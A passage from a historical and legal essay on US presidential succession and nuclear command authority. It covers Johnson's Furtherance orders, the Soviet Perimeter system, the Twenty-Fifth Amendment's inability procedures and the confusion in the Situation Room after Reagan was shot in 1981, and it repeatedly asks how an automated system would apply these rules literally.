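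Neither arrangement covered an attack that killed everyone in the line of succession. Congress had considered that possibility in the 1940s, and *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons* (Legere and Corson, 1969), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recounts several proposals. In 1946 Congressman James Trimble of Arkansas suggested that the highest-ranking surviving officers choose an interim civilian president, who would call the state governors together to elect a president and vice president from among themselves. During the Senate debate on the 1947 Act, Alexander Wiley of Wisconsin moved to add the highest-ranking military officers to the end of the line. Kenneth Wherry, the bill's sponsor, thought this unnecessary. He said that if an attack destroyed the civilian government, the country would be under military government anyway and the highest-ranking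 officer would take over. The Act passed without Wiley's addition.

Legere and Corson returned to the question because a commander in this position could have usable weapons but no lawful president to release them. They considered finding a replacement through a longer line of succession, the military chain of command or a choice the president made beforehand. Wherry's answer was good enough for officers, who know one another's ranks and could work out who was left, but a program that reached the end of the list would have no successor to return.

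### Furtherance

By the time of Clifton's notes the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, in the middle of a series of meetings about Vietnam, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford asked Johnson to change them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records Clifford's explanation that the orders applied if the president "has been killed or cannot be found" and were there to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. The old rule comes down to a condition and an action:

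- **Condition:** the United States is under attack, and the president is dead or nobody can find him.
- **Action:** launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China.

The condition required very little information. It treated a dead president and a missing one alike, so no one had to tell them apart, which would have been difficult. It also applied regardless of who had attacked, with what weapons, on what scale or whether on purpose. If a Soviet crew had fired one missile by mistake and killed Johnson, the rule, applied literally, would have required full nuclear attacks on both the Soviet Union and China, even though China had done nothing. A conventional attack in which the president disappeared would have had the same result.

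Clifford proposed three changes. First, the response could be limited and directed at either country instead of both, since an attack might be small or accidental. Second, the response to a conventional attack would be conventional. Third, commanders would receive two documents instead of one, the second a summary of American agreements with foreign governments about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that he had consulted all the chiefs and commanders, and the service leaders in the room agreed. Johnson authorised the new instructions the next day.

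Clifford's description of the old orders is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which mentions only the Soviet Union as a target for strategic retaliation and forbids attacks on its territory in reply to an assault on forces overseas. Burr does not know which "plan" Clifford meant when he said that it required a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The inclusion of China is easier to explain. The 1960 war plan provided for one undifferentiated attack on the whole Soviet bloc and China. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that it was unfair to hit China if China had not started the war. A later version let the president spare a particular country. Burr infers that Furtherance contained no explicit instruction to spare China. If so, sparing China required a decision by the president, but Furtherance applied only when there was no president to make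 one.

The revision made the orders safer by making them harder to apply mechanically. A commander now had to identify the attacker, distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one and judge whether a small attack was an accident. He also had to decide what counted as a "limited response", a phrase that the available documents do not explain. Software could have applied the old rule with two yes-or-no inputs, but it would have needed something close to an intelligence assessment to apply the new one. Many of the people and sensors that produce such assessments might have been gone by then.

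Under predelegation, the commanders who certified the facts also received the authority. This supplied the certifier that section 19 lacks, but the officers' own power depended on what they certified. The instructions of November 1968 also provided for the "personal authority" of four senior commanders to pass to others if they were unavailable, which created another line of succession below the president's.

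The public record does not show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's changes. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told reporters he had heard that Nixon renewed the authority with modifications. He also claimed, in NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, that some field commanders down to the rank of major had held it. His claim is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's six or seven readers, and with the 1957 authorisation, which extended no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Commanders may have passed the authority further down than the presidents intended.

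### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared decapitation, a strike that kills the leadership before it can order a response. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew in the late 1970s as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, said in an interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles and that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

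The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a system for delivering a launch order after the normal channels had gone. It used rockets that broadcast the order by radio as they flew. The best recent account is in Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, which relies heavily on a book by Valery Yarynich. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes Yarynich as a colonel who helped build the system. In Podvig's account, Perimeter worked in four steps.

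1. In peacetime the forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. When a warning arrived, the top leaders held a conference call and could send a preliminary command that made a launch possible. The participants were probably the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the body that directed the armed forces.
2. The same command gave at least one reserve command post permission to order a launch if certain conditions held.
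3. The post had to confirm that nuclear explosions had taken place and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.
4. If the post then issued the order, command rockets took off and transmitted it directly to individual missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

Launch authority therefore passed from the country's leaders to a crew in a bunker. The crew could act without anyone naming a new general secretary and without knowing who in the Politburo had survived, so the procedure avoided the problems of a disputed succession. But a surviving politician with a good claim to lead the country had no obvious way to stop it.

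On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart in an exercise of the system. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

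The exercise is good evidence that the rockets existed and could launch a missile without help from its local crew. In all the main accounts, someone had to switch the system on beforehand, and it relied on sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The accounts differ on who switched it on. Blair says the General Staff activated it, while Podvig says the preliminary command required the national leadership's approval.

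The more serious dispute is about the crew's role. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Blair describes a small team that had to carry out certain mechanical procedures while machines did everything else. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the operators had. He cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the idea did not win enough support among the leaders and the system never operated that way.

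Korobushin's testimony carries weight because he had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. But it survives only as a summary from an interviewer's notes, and Kataev took part in the conversation although the interviewers preferred to question people alone. In the 1984 exercise the equipment relayed an order, but that doesn't establish whether a crew in a real war would have been free to withhold it. Podvig's documents seem the better evidence of what the leadership approved. Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could have done.

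The accounts do not fully explain why people were kept in the system, but they suggest some reasons. The designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision, and they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Soviet leaders also wanted to be able to treat a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident. Light and pressure sensors could not distinguish an accidental explosion from a deliberate one. Suppose one warhead had gone off by accident during a crisis and destroyed the central command post and the leaders inside it. Applied literally, the conditions would have led to a launch order. A crew could have noticed that there had been only one explosion and waited, if its job went beyond the mechanical procedures Blair describes.

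When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. Kataev then said that his department had regarded all of the early 1980s as a crisis, a "pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night. An off switch protects less if the people in charge of it can believe for years that war is close. Blair wrote that the risk of an accident was impossible to know but clearly increased in a nuclear crisis.

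### The case for standing orders

Both Perimeter and the old Furtherance rule would have been easy to program, because each had a short list of conditions and one response, with none of the vagueness of "inability". Yet Johnson's advisers unanimously wanted to replace the Furtherance rule, and Soviet leaders apparently declined to let Perimeter run by itself. Both rules were simple because they left out things that a decent decision would depend on, above all whether the attack was deliberate. Defining "killed or cannot be found" more precisely would not have fixed that omission.

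Having no standing order is also dangerous. If no one can fire missiles without one man's permission, an enemy has a strong reason to kill him first. A standing order removes that reason, because retaliation will come whether or not he survives.

A standing order deters only an enemy who knows about it, and both governments hid theirs. Slate borrowed a complaint from the film *Dr. Strangelove* to make this point: a secret doomsday machine is useless for deterrence. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater talked about predelegation during the 1964 campaign, Johnson denied any such authority existed and ignored Bundy's advice to correct the record. Almost no documents on the subject became public until the release described in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). One of the Soviet proposals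 for an automatic mode would have notified the adversary when it was switched on, but that proposal failed too. Years later, when a journalist told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about Perimeter, he answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Mere suspicion of such orders may have deterred somebody, but neither government made much use of the deterrence argument.

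A better argument, which does not depend on publicity, is that a leader who knows the forces can respond without him has less reason to hurry. Podvig stresses that the preliminary command was not a launch order, so Soviet leaders could send it on an uncertain warning and then wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Had such an alarm reached the leadership, a leader without a backup might have felt that he had only minutes to fire or lose the chance, while one with a backup could have waited and learned that there was no attack.

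Waiting also depended on enough weapons surviving an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy eighty targets in the United States. Korobushin remembered the policy differently. He told Hines that the main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an enemy launch. If he was right, the Soviet forces made much less use of the extra time than Podvig's account implies.

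Blair did not find the case for standing orders persuasive. He called the American arrangements a version of the Soviet machine with less gadgetry, and in 1993 he urged the president to revoke any remaining predelegation. But standing orders can let a leader wait for proof of an attack, so abolishing them could carry its own risk, particularly for a country whose leader an enemy could kill with little warning. That benefit does not justify everything in the orders. Johnson did not need to threaten China to wait for proof of a Soviet attack, and the 1968 changes removed that threat while leaving the backup in place.

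Blair believed that American predelegation had lasted at least until the mid-1980s and presumably continued. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether it had survived or been replaced by plans to keep someone in the line of succession alive. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* cites a report by the news agency Interfax that Russia has modernised Perimeter.

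## 1967: how the Twenty-Fifth Amendment works and where it is silent

Eisenhower's nuclear instructions applied only during an attack, so he also needed a rule for ordinary illness. He had a heart attack in 1955, an operation for ileitis in 1956 and a stroke in 1957. On 5 February 1958 he wrote to Nixon to record what they had agreed.

Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, describes the terms of Eisenhower's letter to Nixon. Eisenhower could tell Nixon that he was unable to serve, and Nixon would then act as president without becoming president. If Eisenhower could not communicate, Nixon would decide whether Eisenhower was unable to serve, after whatever consultation Nixon thought appropriate. Eisenhower alone would decide when to take his powers back. The letter listed disease, accidents and a failure of communications while Eisenhower was travelling as possible causes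 of inability. It also covered an inability lasting only hours, if something urgent needed a decision.

The agreement established who would certify that the president was unable to serve, which the clause of 1787 had not done. But it bound only the two men who made it and did not require them to notify anyone else, so a commander who heard that Nixon was in charge would have had no document to confirm it. If the president had again been unconscious for six hours, the agreement, applied literally, would have put Nixon in command as soon as Nixon decided that he was in command.

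Kennedy and Johnson adopted similar terms in August 1961. Kennedy's assassination left the country without a vice president, so on 23 December 1963 Johnson made a version of the agreement with Speaker McCormack. If Johnson had fallen into a coma after his meeting with the Joint Chiefs ten weeks later, McCormack would have held the letter recording their agreement while the generals looked to McNamara for orders.

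The assassination also persuaded Congress to replace private letters with a constitutional amendment. Bayh led the work in the Senate, and Emanuel Celler and Richard Poff led it in the House. Feerick belonged to an American Bar Association group whose principles matched the final text. Some members wanted a short amendment that left the procedure to ordinary legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024) records the objections that Congress might gain too much power over the presidency, change the rules too often or never pass any. The drafters therefore put the whole procedure into the Constitution. The House approved its version by 368 to 29, the Senate approved the final text by 68 to 5, and the states completed ratification on 10 February 1967, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth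 Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* (2024).

### Sections 1 and 2: keeping both offices filled

Section 1 made Tyler's precedent part of the Constitution for a president's death, resignation or removal. It does not cover inability, so a vice president who steps in for a sick president no longer risks displacing him permanently, which Arthur feared doing in 1881.

Under Section 2, when the vice presidency is vacant, the president nominates a replacement, whom a majority of each house must confirm. Before 1967 the office had been vacant sixteen times, for about 37 of the republic's 178 years. Between 1967 and 2020 it was vacant twice, for just under two months in 1973 and a little over four months in 1974. Section 2 probably helps an automated force more than any change to the rules further down the line of succession could, because the disputes over Speakers, "Officers" and bumping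 matter only when there is no vice president to take over.

### Section 3: the president certifies himself

Section 3 lets a president voluntarily hand his powers to the vice president. The vice president becomes acting president as soon as the president sends the Speaker and the president pro tempore a written declaration that he is unable to discharge his powers and duties. The president takes his powers back by sending a second declaration, which nobody can contest. An earlier draft seemed to allow a challenge, but the House insisted on removing it because a president who might not get his powers back would hesitate to give them up.

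By the end of 2020 presidents had used Section 3 three times. Ronald Reagan transferred his powers to George H. W. Bush for just under nine hours on 13 July 1985, while surgeons removed a cancerous polyp. George W. Bush transferred his to Cheney on 29 June 2002 and 21 July 2007, both for colonoscopies and each time for a little over two hours. Goldstein counts at least three more occasions, under Jimmy Carter, the elder Bush and Bill Clinton, when a president was ready to hand over power but did not need a general anaesthetic after all.

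Boyden Gray, George H. W. Bush's White House counsel, worked out the procedure with the chief of staff and the White House doctor. In an interview quoted in *When Law and Politics Collide*, he called it "just a decision tree" and described it much as a programmer might: "If X then go to Y; if Z then go back to A." He said it worked perfectly when Bush went into the hospital with a thyroid problem.

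Section 3 suits a machine well because one person, the president, both knows the facts and has the authority to declare them. Even so, software that looked for an explicit reference to Section 3 might have left Reagan in command during his surgery in 1985. He at first maintained that he was acting under a private agreement with his vice president, not under Section 3, and conceded only later that he had used the section.

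The president also certifies his own recovery, which is riskier. Critics complained that Reagan took his powers back shortly after waking up. In 1988 a commission that Bayh co-chaired with Herbert Brownell, Eisenhower's former attorney general, suggested that presidents expect to stay out of power for perhaps 24 or 48 hours after an anaesthetic. Smith, in *Presidency*, asks whether anyone would trust a person to start a nuclear attack but not to drive a car or sign a contract. Applied literally, Section 3 restores command to a groggy president as soon as he sends the letter.

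### Section 4: declarations and clocks

Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not declare his own inability, and it has never been used. It works as a sequence of letters and deadlines. *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, Feerick's essay for the Heritage Foundation, gives the full text.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Who then holds the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of inability | The vice president and a majority of the fifteen department heads write to the Speaker and the president pro tempore | None | The vice president |
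| Declaration of recovery | The president writes to the same two leaders | None | The vice president, on the usual reading |
| Renewed declaration | The vice president and a majority of department heads write again | Four days after the president's letter | The vice president; the president if no letter comes |
| Assembly | Congress meets, if it is not already in session | 48 hours | The vice president |
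| Decision | Each house votes separately | 21 days after Congress receives the renewed declaration or, if it was not in session, after it has to assemble | The vice president if two-thirds of each house find the president unable; otherwise the president |

The 21-day limit, like the four-day one, was a compromise: the Senate wanted no limit on Congress's deliberations, and the House wanted ten days. Speaker McCormack suggested the 48-hour deadline for Congress to assemble so that a recess could not delay the decision.

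A program would need to record both when a declaration was sent and when it was received. The first declaration takes effect when it is sent, but Congress's 21 days start when it receives the renewed declaration. The Justice Department has advised that not every official has to sign the declaration, as long as there is reliable evidence that each one agreed. A program that required nine signatures could therefore reject a valid declaration, but one that accepted other evidence of agreement would need a way to assess its reliability.

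### A contested case

Suppose a president behaves erratically after a head injury while Congress is in session. At nine o'clock on Monday 1 March, the vice president and nine department heads send their declaration that the president is unable to do the job. Command passes to the vice president at nine, even if the Speaker's staff do not open the letter until eleven.

At noon on Thursday 4 March the president writes that no inability exists. On Sunday 7 March the vice president and the same nine department heads send a second declaration, which both congressional leaders receive that day. Congress now has until Sunday 28 March to decide. The House votes first, on 18 March. With all 435 members voting, the vice president needs 290 votes and gets 301. On 22 March the Senate votes 64 to 36 in his favor, three votes short of the 67 he needs. The president resumes his powers immediately, without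 waiting for the deadline.

If Congress had been in recess on 7 March, it would have had to assemble by 9 March and decide by 30 March. If three more senators had voted that the president was unable to serve, the vice president would have continued as acting president. The president would still have kept his office and could have sent another declaration of recovery the next day, because the amendment does not limit how many he may send.

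On the usual reading, an automated force would have obeyed the vice president from nine o'clock on 1 March until the Senate announced its result on 22 March. Every event it needed to track would have left a dated record. A smaller difficulty is that the "four days" could end at noon on 8 March, 96 hours after the president's letter, or at midnight that day. A renewed declaration sent at three that afternoon would be valid only if the period ran until midnight.

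The vice president lost the vote but commanded the armed forces for three weeks. Brian Kalt, a law professor who wrote *Unable*, a book about Section 4, thinks such a delay could sometimes be the section's main benefit. In a 2018 letter to Just Security, he pointed out that impeaching and removing a president takes fewer votes than keeping him out of power under Section 4, but that in an emergency the section could at least provide some time.

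### Who commands during the four days

Between noon on 4 March and the second declaration on 7 March, both the president and the vice president could claim to be in command. Under the amendment, a president who sends his letter "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" the vice president and department heads object within four days.

The president's best argument is that "when" means he resumes his powers as soon as he sends the letter and loses them again if an objection arrives. Kalt rejects this reading, but in a passage that Hot Air (2018) quotes, he concedes that the text is ambiguous and that commentators have often read it this way. In an earlier book, he describes how the ambiguity could leave two people claiming the presidency.

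The vice president can also point to the wording. Under Section 4 he takes over "immediately", a word that the drafters did not use for the president's return. Section 3 lets the vice president act only "until" the president sends a letter ending the transfer, and Section 4 has no such "until". The drafting history favours him even more. Bayh, Celler and several expert witnesses told Congress that the vice president would stay in charge during the challenge period. The House also voted down Representative Arch Moore's proposal to let the president return immediately, a proposal that would have been pointless if the text already allowed it. There was a practical reason for keeping the vice president in charge, since a deranged president who regained his powers on his own word could dismiss the cabinet before it objected.

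Goldstein considers the question nearly settled, but for years the White House's instructions were less certain. After the shooting of Reagan in 1981, when nobody signed the transfer papers, the counsel's office compiled a binder of plans that ran to nearly 200 pages by the middle of 1982, according to Fordham Law News. The Reagan, Bush and Clinton versions described the vice president's case as "more persuasive" but the matter as "unclear". They also contained a draft letter for a returning president that seems to assume he resumes power at once. Goldstein traces the doubt to three staff memos from the Ford and Carter years. One correctly put the vice president in charge, another was wrong on a related point, and the last reported uncertainty after a search its author admitted was incomplete.

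The binder also omits a compromise the drafters had discussed. The president can return before the four days are up if the vice president agrees, because the period is only a maximum, as Poff told the House. It is less clear whether a majority of the department heads could let him back over the vice president's objection. Goldstein thinks they could, by analogy with the rule that either house of Congress alone can restore the president.

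A program could easily get this wrong. At one o'clock on 4 March, it would have a letter from the president and no objection on file. If the programmer had treated the lack of an objection on file as proof that there was none, the program would give the president command and then take it away on 7 March. The drafting history gives a lawyer ample reason to reject that result, but none of that reasoning appears in the amendment's text.

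### Counting the department heads

The department heads who vote are "the principal officers of the executive departments". The drafters linked this phrase to a list in the U.S. Code, so an ambassador or intelligence chief has no vote even if the president has given them cabinet rank. The White House plan recommended getting the agreement of everyone with cabinet rank anyway, to avoid doubt. Their agreement might help politically, but a machine that counted them all would use the wrong total.

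The status of acting secretaries is a bigger problem under Section 4 than in the line of succession, because one of them could decide whether a declaration is valid. Robert Kennedy told the Senate that deputies would become acting heads of their departments when cabinet posts were vacant. Feerick concludes that acting heads can and should take part. Kennedy also recalled that Wilson had fired his secretary of state for calling cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill. If acting heads did not count, a president might be able to block a Section 4 declaration by dismissing secretaries before they signed it.

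One argument against counting acting department heads is that the amendment refers to "principal officers", and a deputy who is running a department for a month is not obviously its principal officer. Bayh himself at one point told the Senate that acting heads could not take part. A president can also often install an acting head without a new Senate vote, so counting acting heads might let him choose some of the officials who judge whether he is able to serve.

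Suppose ten departments have confirmed secretaries and five have acting heads. Six of the confirmed secretaries sign with the vice president, and everyone else refuses. If acting heads count, the declaration fails because it needs eight of the fifteen heads. If they do not count, six is a majority of the ten confirmed secretaries but not of the fifteen departments. The amendment does not specify which total to use. The drafting history favours counting acting heads, though less decisively than it favours the vice president in the four-day dispute. The Justice Department could settle the question in advance with a published opinion, as Goldstein recommends.

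### No vice president, or an unable one

Sections 3 and 4 both depend on a working vice president, who receives the president's powers and, under Section 4, must also join the declaration that the president is unable to serve. Without a vice president, the fifteen department heads could not use the amendment to transfer those powers, even if they all agreed that the president was in a coma.

If the vice presidency is vacant, the 1947 Act puts the Speaker next but does not specify who declares the president unable. Feerick has suggested that the Speaker could decide alone, because a legal duty to act when something happens normally includes the power to determine that it has happened. The Justice Department took that view of vice presidents before 1967. The White House plans have the Speaker act together with a majority of the department heads, as a vice president would.

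Feerick's approach is quick and needs no new law. But it would give the Speaker more freedom than the vice president, who needs eight others to agree, even though the Speaker is more likely to be an opponent of the president. The president and Speaker belonged to different parties in 36 of the 52 years after 1969. The White House version seems fairer, but it is in a manual with no legal force, so a Speaker could ignore it. An automated force that applied the statute literally could identify the successor under either approach but could not determine whether he had taken over yet.

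*The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) points out that if the president dies, the vice president automatically succeeds him under Section 1, even if the vice president is incapacitated. If the new president is in a coma, he cannot sign a Section 3 letter or nominate a vice president, and without a vice president no one can use Section 4. An automated force applying the amendment literally would recognise a commander in chief who could not give orders, and it would have no procedure for replacing him.

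Cheney, who had suffered four heart attacks before taking office, prepared for part of this. He wrote a letter of resignation for an aide to give to George W. Bush if Cheney became incapacitated. The resignation would have let Bush nominate a replacement, but only while Bush himself was well. Bush never received the letter, which Fordham Law School has published with a memo explaining its purpose. Goldstein knows of no other vice president who has taken this precaution.

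A similar gap appears once a vice president is acting as president. If he then becomes unable to do the job, he cannot use Section 3 and nobody can use Section 4 against him, because both would transfer the president's powers to the vice president, and he already holds that office.

The drafters knew about these gaps but left them open because they feared a longer, more complicated amendment would not pass. In *Presidential inability*, Feerick (2015) proposes repairs that would not require another amendment. Fordham Law School's *Presidential Succession Clinic Report* recommends that Congress create procedures, modelled on the amendment, for declaring either the vice president alone or both the president and vice president unable to serve. The original clause of 1787 lets Congress legislate for double inability, so this looks like the most achievable repair.

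### The body that Congress never created

Congress may by law name some "other body" to take the department heads' place. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee worried that the country might end up with two bodies that could each declare the president unable to serve. Bayh assured him that a new body would replace the department heads. The vice president would have to agree in either case.

Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland introduced bills in 2017 and 2020 to create a panel of doctors and former senior officials, whom congressional leaders of both parties would appoint. Each bill had more than sixty co-sponsors, but the full House did not vote on either.

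The main argument for such a panel is that the president could not fire its members. Its membership would also be fixed, so a program would not have to determine whether acting secretaries may vote. Opponents reply that letting outsiders judge the president might violate the separation of powers. The drafters preferred department heads because they see the president at work and owe him their jobs, which gives the public more reason to believe them if they declare him unable to serve. A president could also veto the bill, and would be most likely to do so when his own fitness was in question. A panel therefore has a realistic chance only if Congress creates it under a president whose fitness is not in dispute.

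### A Congress that cannot meet

Section 4 has no provision for a Congress that cannot gather. Suppose an attack destroys the Capitol and injures the president, who then disputes a declaration of inability. If Congress was not in session, its 21 days to decide start when it is "required to assemble", whether or not anyone arrives. Read literally, Section 4 returns the president's powers unless two-thirds of both houses vote against him within that time, even if Congress never meets.

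The literal reading seems stronger. The Senate's negotiators had wanted no time limit, but the final text sets one and states what happens if Congress misses it. The literal reading also prevents a vice president from staying in power by keeping Congress from meeting. The vice president could object that "Congress shall decide the issue" assumes there is a Congress to decide it, and that an impaired president would be especially dangerous after an attack.

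A Congress with few surviving members might still be able to meet. The Yale clinic, writing for Just Security, takes two-thirds to mean two-thirds of the members present. If three survivors formed a House under the provisional quorum rule, two of them could provide the House's two-thirds vote against the president. A program would record the required majority, but the president would have an obvious reason to dispute it.

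Even an undamaged Congress would have to improvise. *The Incapacitation of a President and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Just Security, 2018) summarises the clinic's reader's guide to the amendment, which found that neither house had standing procedures for such a case. The guide recommended that both houses decide beforehand which committees would handle it and how members would deliberate.

### Why "inability" has no definition

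At the Constitutional Convention, John Dickinson asked what "disability" covered and who would judge it. The record contains no reply. As Gustafson observes, the amendment's drafters answered the second question 180 years later. They deliberately left the first open.

Poff told the House that a definition of inability would have "a rigidity which, in application, might sometimes be unrealistic". Feerick writes that the drafters deliberately left the term undefined because they feared a definition would leave out situations that ought to count and discourage transfers of power that ought to happen. Besides capture, Bayh's examples of inability at a 1965 hearing included foreign travel and a breakdown in communications. According to Feerick, the drafters meant to exclude unpopularity, incompetence, impeachable conduct, poor judgment and laziness.

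Leaving all this out of the amendment's text led to a mistake in the White House's contingency plans. The Clinton version stated that the drafting history gave "no guidance" on a president who was kidnapped or missing, but Goldstein shows that both Bayh and Celler had said such cases counted. If White House lawyers could miss those statements, a programmer working only from the amendment would have little chance of finding them.

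Some critics want a medical test. In the 1990s a working group of neurologists, historians, lawyers and others met partly because the amendment deals with medical conditions but doesn't call for expert medical opinion. Requiring a diagnosis would make it harder for a cabinet to remove a president over policy, or for a president to hide an illness with the help of loyal colleagues. It would also produce a document that an automated force could check.

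But a missing or captured president has no diagnosis, and Bayh's example of the missiles suggests that even a clear diagnosis may not settle the question. Under the Yale guide, medical evidence should therefore inform the decision but not determine it. In 2026 the Yale group rejected both strictly requiring a diagnosis and letting inability mean whatever the vice president and department heads say it means. The group would let officials infer a medical inability from a pattern of behaviour after consulting doctors who know the president.

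This seems a reasonable standard for people, but it depends on judgment at every step, and courts might not correct officials who apply it badly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has been reluctant to decide questions that the Constitution assigns to other branches, so the president, the vice president, the cabinet and Congress may make the final decision on inability.

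A narrower statutory test might work better than a general definition. Congress could list a few clear conditions, such as unconsciousness or general anaesthesia, in which officials should always seek a transfer, and leave other cases to judgment. Goldstein proposes a similar practice. He once thought officials might reasonably hesitate in such cases, but now believes national security requires them to use Section 4 routinely whenever a president is unconscious and has not signed a Section 3 letter. Until they send their declaration, the unconscious president remains commander in chief, and a machine applying the amendment literally would keep waiting for his orders.

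## 30 March 1981: the shooting of Reagan and Haig's claim to be in control

At about half past two on 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Surgeons kept Reagan under general anaesthetic for more than two hours, and nobody declared him unable to serve during that time. He therefore remained commander in chief while his secretaries of state and defense argued in the White House basement about who had authority over what.

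Historians know what officials said in the Situation Room because Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put his own tape recorder on the table, although custom forbade recording there. Allen published selections with commentary through the Hoover Institution (2001). The Reagan Library holds fuller transcripts, but the typists marked many speakers only as "Voice", so it is often unclear who held which opinion.

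### The first two hours

Reagan walked into the hospital, collapsed and had a blood transfusion. An aide who was there said Reagan stayed conscious until the doctors anaesthetised him, and winked at his staff from the trolley. So for a while he might have been able to sign a letter handing his powers to Vice President George H. W. Bush.

Bush was on an aircraft over Texas. It had to refuel before returning to Washington, and he wasn't due there until half past six. According to the Reagan Library's *March 30, 1981*, the annotated transcript of the first tape, the aircraft had no secure voice link but could exchange secure messages.

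At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, the White House counsellor, called from the hospital. He "reaffirmed" that the national command authority rested with Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, while Bush was away. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state and a retired general, was to calm foreign governments. Meese was one of Reagan's closest advisers but was in neither the line of succession nor the chain of command, so his call could only relay an existing arrangement.

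The group also wanted to know the location of the nuclear "footballs", the briefcases that hold the release codes. Haig said one was near Bush. Allen knew of a duplicate in a closet at the military aide's office, and Haig told them to bring it over. When Haig later asked whether they had one, Allen answered, "Right there." Donald Regan, the treasury secretary, warned Haig to be careful and not to "elevate it". The briefcase's presence did not give anyone in the room a president's authority to use it.

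### Haig and Weinberger on the alert

Nobody yet knew whether Hinckley had acted alone, and the Pentagon reported more Soviet submarines than usual off the East Coast. Weinberger telephoned General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and asked for what he called a standby alert. He pointed out that Strategic Air Command had gone on alert when Kennedy was killed. Haig asked Weinberger whether he was raising readiness, and Weinberger said no.

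Weinberger then learned that a missile from the nearest Soviet submarine would arrive about two minutes sooner than normal. He had the on-duty bomber crews move nearer to their aircraft, which would save three or four minutes. Meanwhile Haig had gone upstairs and told reporters that no alert measures were necessary or contemplated. "I'm not a liar," he protested when he came back. Weinberger replied that he hadn't known Haig was going to make a statement, and that information was arriving every three or four minutes.

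They could not agree on what to call the change. American forces use a five-step readiness scale called DEFCON, on which five is normal. Allen suggested that this was a change of degree within DEFCON 5, and Weinberger agreed. Somebody else thought Weinberger had probably raised the bombers to four, then learned that they were always at four. Weinberger's descriptions also varied. He first said the crews were moving to their planes, but later told Bush they were waiting in an alert room. He told Haig he had moved them because of the shooting, but told Bush it was because of the submarines.

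Haig and Weinberger argued about authority when they discussed whether to launch the airborne command post, a Boeing 747 from which leaders could direct a war. Weinberger said that until Bush arrived, "the command authority is what I have". Haig laughed, told him he had better read the Constitution, and said they could reach the vice president whenever they wanted.

Weinberger had a better claim than Haig to give orders to bomber crews, because he was in the chain of command and Haig was not. A secretary of defense could himself order precautions such as moving crews across a base. But Weinberger's broader claim, that command had passed to him because Bush was in the air, repeats the mistake in the 1964 notes that gave McNamara the power. Haig was right that a vice president who can be reached by radio does not lose his place to the secretary of defense. Neither man mentioned that Bush could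 not exercise command because nobody had transferred Reagan's powers to him.

Others in the room were just as confused. In the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)*, one speaker tells Weinberger that he has the command authority but that Haig has "the succession authority". No American law divides authority this way. Another asks what the Constitution provides "when the right man is not available to make a decision". Around five o'clock someone wondered whether they had notified Strom Thurmond, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and a speaker correctly said that the Speaker of the House came next, then Thurmond.

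### "In control here"

Haig first claimed privately to be in charge. David Gergen, a White House aide, asked him whether the president was under sedation. Haig answered that Reagan was not on the operating table, and Gergen corrected him. Haig said that in that case "the helm is right here", in his own chair, "constitutionally, until the vice president gets here". Allen and Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, knew this was wrong but did not want to start a quarrel.

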